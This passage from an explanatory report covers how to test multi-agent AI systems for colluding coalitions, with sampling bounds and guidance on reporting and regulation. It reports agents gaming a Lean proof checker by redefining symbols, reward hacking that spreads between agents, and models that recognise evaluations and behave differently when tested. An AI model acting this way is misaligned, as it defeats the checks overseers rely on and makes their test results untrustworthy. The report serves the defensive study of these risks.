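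If live colluders do less damage than this, as the Kimi-K2 agents probably would, the tester knows that the attack search is too weak. If they do more, they must have changed the other agents' choices, and the difference is the damage caused by persuasion.

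## What can be concluded when no coalition succeeds

If a tester finds no successful attack, the system may be sound, the attacks may have been too weak, or the tester may never have tried a coalition that could succeed. The last possibility is the easiest to quantify.

### Drawing coalitions at random

Suppose a tester draws 299 coalitions at random, attacks the system through each, and fails every time. If 1% or more of all coalitions could succeed under that test, the tester would fail all 299 times with a probability of less than 5%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of coalitions would succeed under the same test. In general, *m* failures in a row give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*m* on the fraction of coalitions that would succeed.

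This limit doesn't depend on the number of agents, but random testing still can't replace enumeration when dangerous coalitions are rare. A hundred agents can form 75,287,520 five-member coalitions, so a limit of 1% allows about 750,000 dangerous ones. If ten thousand randomly chosen coalitions all failed, the limit would fall to about 22,500 coalitions. If exactly one coalition is dangerous, ten thousand random tests have a 0.013% chance of finding it.

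Random testing works much better when an attack needs only a few of the coalition's members. The payment company's opener and confirmer can misuse the shortcut no matter who the other three members are, and about one in 500 five-member coalitions includes both. The table assumes that an attack works whenever the coalition contains all the agents the attack needs.

| Particular agents the attack needs | Share of five-member coalitions that contain them | Chance that 299 tests find it | Chance that 10,000 tests find it |
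|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.0062% | 1.8% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.00013% | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.0000013% | 0.0004% | 0.013% |

Random sampling is a reasonable way to look for dangerous pairs among a hundred agents, but it is nearly useless for finding an attack that needs four or five particular agents.

The calculation also counts a coalition as harmless if the tester's attack fails, but learned attackers often miss attacks that would work. Testers can roughly correct for this by planting weaknesses and measuring how many the search finds. If it finds only half, 299 failed attacks limit the share of dangerous coalitions to about 2% instead of 1%, provided that real weaknesses are no harder to find than the planted ones.

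### Probably stable outcomes

Game theory has a formal version of this guarantee. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) gives the example of a department head who wants to divide bonuses so that every group of employees gets at least what it could earn on its own. To check a division directly, she would have to know what every group could earn, and a hundred employees can form about 10³⁰ groups.

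Balcan and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. Let x(S) be the total paid to the members of group S, v(S) what the group could earn alone, and Q a probability distribution over groups. A division is ε-probably stable if

Pr[x(S) ≥ v(S)] ≥ 1 − ε, where S is drawn at random from Q.

To find such a division, the department head samples *m* groups, learns what each could earn, and computes the cheapest division that pays every sampled group at least that much. This is a linear program with *m* constraints instead of 2ⁿ. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the result is ε-probably stable with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the risk of an unrepresentative sample, and ε is the share of groups that may still be dissatisfied. These two allowances are the "probably" and "approximately" in the usual name for such guarantees.

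The department head chooses the division after seeing the sample, which takes more data than testing a finished design. For a choice among *c* candidates, a standard bound in the same paper asks for

(1/ε) × ln(c/δ) samples.

With one fixed design, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 300 coalitions, close to the 299 above. If a company tries 1,000 configurations and keeps one that passes every sampled test, it needs 991 coalitions. A company that patches its agents after every failure and reruns the same 299 coalitions is also selecting a configuration by its test results, so its final clean result is weaker evidence than it appears. Drawing 299 new coalitions for the last test avoids this.

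Probable stability is an average over Q and does not measure how the worst group fares. Suppose the opener and the confirmer could earn 100 by working together, and no group without both could earn anything. A division of earnings that pays nobody satisfies 99.8% of five-member groups, so it is 1%-probably stable under random sampling, even though those two employees would gain 100 by leaving together.

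Balcan and colleagues assume that future coalitions will resemble those already observed. This is plausible for employees who form project teams out of habit, but an attacker can pick the one group that succeeds. Accidental coalitions aren't random samples either, since they are more likely among agents that share a model or a message board. A tester can sample such groups more often, but the guarantee is still an average, now over the new distribution.

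### Repeated runs

Language-model agents can respond differently each time, so one failed attempt does not show that a coalition is harmless. If a coalition succeeds in 10% of runs, the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the tester instead runs each of 299 randomly chosen coalitions once and all of them fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average success rate across coalitions is at most 1%. A 1% average could mean that 1% of coalitions always succeed, or that 10% of them succeed one time in ten.

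Testing every coalition removes the risk of missing one, but the more coalitions there are, the greater the chance that a dangerous one fails every run by luck. In a team of seven agents, each of the 35 possible trios must fail 652 times in a row before the tester can be 95% confident that all their success rates are below 1%. The resulting 22,820 runs would cost about $19,000 at the 82 cents per run that Hagag and colleagues paid for their coding task. For five-member coalitions among 20 agents, the same confidence would take about 19.5 million runs and cost $16 million. These figures assume independent runs and apply only to the attacks the tester used.

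A success rate of 1% may also be far too high. An attacker who can try 299 times at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester should therefore base the target rate on how many attempts the deployed system would allow.

### An interval for the worst case

The tester needs both an attack search and a certificate to bound the worst damage, D(k), from below and above. Suppose the most damaging trio the search finds at the payment company steals an average of $8,000 a day in fresh runs, and the company's payment software has a proven limit of $50,000 a day. D(3) then lies between $8,000 and $50,000 a day, unless sampling error has inflated the lower bound or the proof of the upper bound relies on a false assumption.

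A few hundred failed random attacks would not change the lower or upper bound on the worst-case probability of failure. The lower bound stays the same because none of them was more successful than the worst attack already found, and the upper bound stays the same because the worst trio may not have been tested. If a company has no certificate and has found no successful attack, this probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, however many random tests its system has passed.

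The company can deploy the system if it can absorb a loss of $50,000 a day, and it already knows that the system is unsafe if it cannot absorb $8,000. If its tolerance is in between, the interval doesn't show whether the system is safe enough to deploy, and the midpoint of $29,000 is not an estimate of the risk. When the interval is wide, the company doesn't know whether its attackers are weak or its proven bound is loose.

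More work on the attacks may raise the lower bound, and a more detailed proof may reduce the upper bound. Changing the system is often the quickest remedy. If the company cuts the daily limit to $15,000, the upper bound falls to $15,000 without anyone learning more about the reviewers.

Comparing the two bounds also checks the certificate's assumptions. If an attack steals $60,000 in a day under the original limit, at least one of those assumptions must be false. For example, the model may have left out a payment channel.

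### When deployment differs from the test

Both bounds apply only to the system the tester examined, as it behaved during the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from deployment, according to a summary of the same name by Fattahi (2026). Suppose agents recognise 90% of tests and never collude when they do. Only about 30 of 299 clean tests then show their normal behaviour, and the upper bound on the collusion rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If they recognise every test, the results give no bound.

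Agents' suspicion that they are being tested matters most when the test is whether they collude without instructions. A tester who trains or instructs the colluders doesn't depend on their willingness to collude, although the honest agents may still be more alert than usual if they suspect a test. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists honeypot evaluations as one control. In these, testers tell agents that nobody is monitoring them and check whether their behaviour changes. A change is a warning sign, but no change is weaker evidence, since the agents may not believe that they are unmonitored.

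Updates can also make a test result obsolete. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to define which events trigger a review, including model updates and tool changes. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes such as prompt refinements.

That distinction is risky when testing for collusion. If one of 20 agents gets a new tool, 3,876 of the 15,504 five-member coalitions include that agent and clearly need retesting. The other coalitions may need retesting too, because their members might persuade the agent to use the tool for them. A small change to a prompt that all the agents share can affect every coalition.

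A limit on coalition size also gives little protection if an attacker can create more agents. In a Sybil attack, one agent presents itself as many separate ones. An attacker who registers eight extra reviewers alongside the original seven controls 8 of 15 votes without corrupting any of the original reviewers. A certificate against three colluding accounts may therefore not protect against even one attacker who can register more accounts. The Department recommends identity systems that show which accounts belong to the same person or organisation, so that *k* can be the number of parties behind the agents.

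### Coalitions that grow during operation

A coalition that is within the tested limit may grow far beyond it within hours. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematical problems by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs, along with instructions not to cheat.

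One agent discovered that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission, which turned a hard problem into a trivial one that the checker accepted. Every agent could then see the trick in the library. The first accepted submission closed a problem permanently, so honest agents risked losing a problem to a cheat while they were still working on it. The group had solved 37 problems correctly before the discovery. The exploit spread over about 27 minutes, and cheating agents used it to claim the remaining 34.

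| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then used the exploit | 5% |
| Reported or challenged the cheating | 24% |
| Remained unaware of it | 62% |

A certificate against five colluders would have stopped applying within half an hour, since about 14 agents ended up cheating. The study is better evidence of how bad behaviour spreads than of what a coalition can do, because each cheater could use the trick alone. The agents also influenced one another, so the percentages describe a single group rather than 100 independent observations.

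The agents who objected outnumbered those who cheated, and nobody had told them to act as monitors. They warned others, filed bug reports and proposed better checks, but they could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem. Nobody was reading their reports in real time. A company that counts on agents to report collusion therefore has to test how quickly someone acts on a report. The appropriate *k* is the size a coalition can reach before anyone stops it. If people had read the reports once an hour, *k* would have been at least 14 here.

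In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). He suggests that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. In the DeepMind study, honest agents came across the exploit in a library that all the agents used. If that explains the difference, agents are least likely to report collusion unprompted when the colluders meet somewhere honest agents never visit.

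Using several different models may not contain the spread. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that agents built on small open models passed on cheating strategies to stronger commercial models through code and shared memory. Some cheating also survived a step that combined or selected among several agents' answers. However, Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate, though Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

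A tester can measure how a coalition grows by planting one cheating agent and counting how many others join it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) includes such an experiment, with networks of 256 agents. Some networks are clustered and others random, and the honest agents either stay silent or post warnings. The payment company could compare networks in the same way to choose who may read whose comments.

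### What a test report should declare

Readers can't interpret a finding that no coalition succeeded unless they know which coalitions the tester tried and what those coalitions could do. A report needs at least the five items below. The examples describe a test of a seven-agent team.

| Item | Example | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition size | All 35 trios, with accounts under one owner counted as one agent | A fourth colluder may be enough to control the result |
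| Powers | Members can vote, comment and edit invoice summaries, but cannot create accounts | An attack may need a permission that the test withheld |
| Information | Members share a private channel and know the other agents' prompts | Colluders who know less may miss the best attack |
| Search budget | 50 rounds of improvement per trio, then 652 fresh runs of the best attack; the search found 8 of 10 planted flaws | A short or weak search finds little even in an unsafe system |
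| Criterion | The team fails if any trio gets a fraudulent invoice paid in 1% of runs or more | A test of the colluders' gains can miss sabotage, and an average can hide one dangerous trio |

The test report should identify the versions of the models, prompts and tools, so readers can tell whether the result still applies. If the tester drew coalitions at random, the report should give the distribution they were drawn from. If the result relies on a certificate, the report should list the assumptions next to the bound, because a bound of $50,000 a day that assumes every payment passes through particular software may not hold if some payments bypass it.

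### What official guidance asks for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews scientific evidence for policymakers and imposes no testing requirements. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in an article about the report that it makes no specific policy recommendations.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for companies that provide models. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. A company that only assembles a payment team from models it has bought is not normally one of these providers.

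A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists cascading failures and the exploitation of one agent by another among the hazards of agentic systems. It suggests practices such as attack exercises on tools and on the logic that coordinates the agents, and modeling how errors spread and accumulate. It warns that tests before deployment are not enough to predict how agents will behave in operation, and it describes its findings as exploratory.

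The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* advises organisations to evaluate interacting agents as a system. The 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues, supported by the Australian government, recommends testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, that gradually increase the possible harm. But it explicitly excludes adversarial scenarios and focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones.

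IMDA's framework is the most specific of these documents. It identifies collusion as a risk even when nobody instructs the agents to collude, such as when pricing agents settle on higher prices. It recommends that organisations test agents individually and together, in realistic conditions, and repeat the tests on varied data to catch rare behaviour. It also recommends gradual deployment and continued monitoring, because some failures may appear only over time. When Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, its digital ministry, MDDI, announced that IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agentic applications.

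IMDA's advice on testing does not set a coalition size, a search budget or a pass mark. One system-level test it gives as an example checks how compromising one agent affects the others. This kind of test cannot reveal an attack that needs several colluders.
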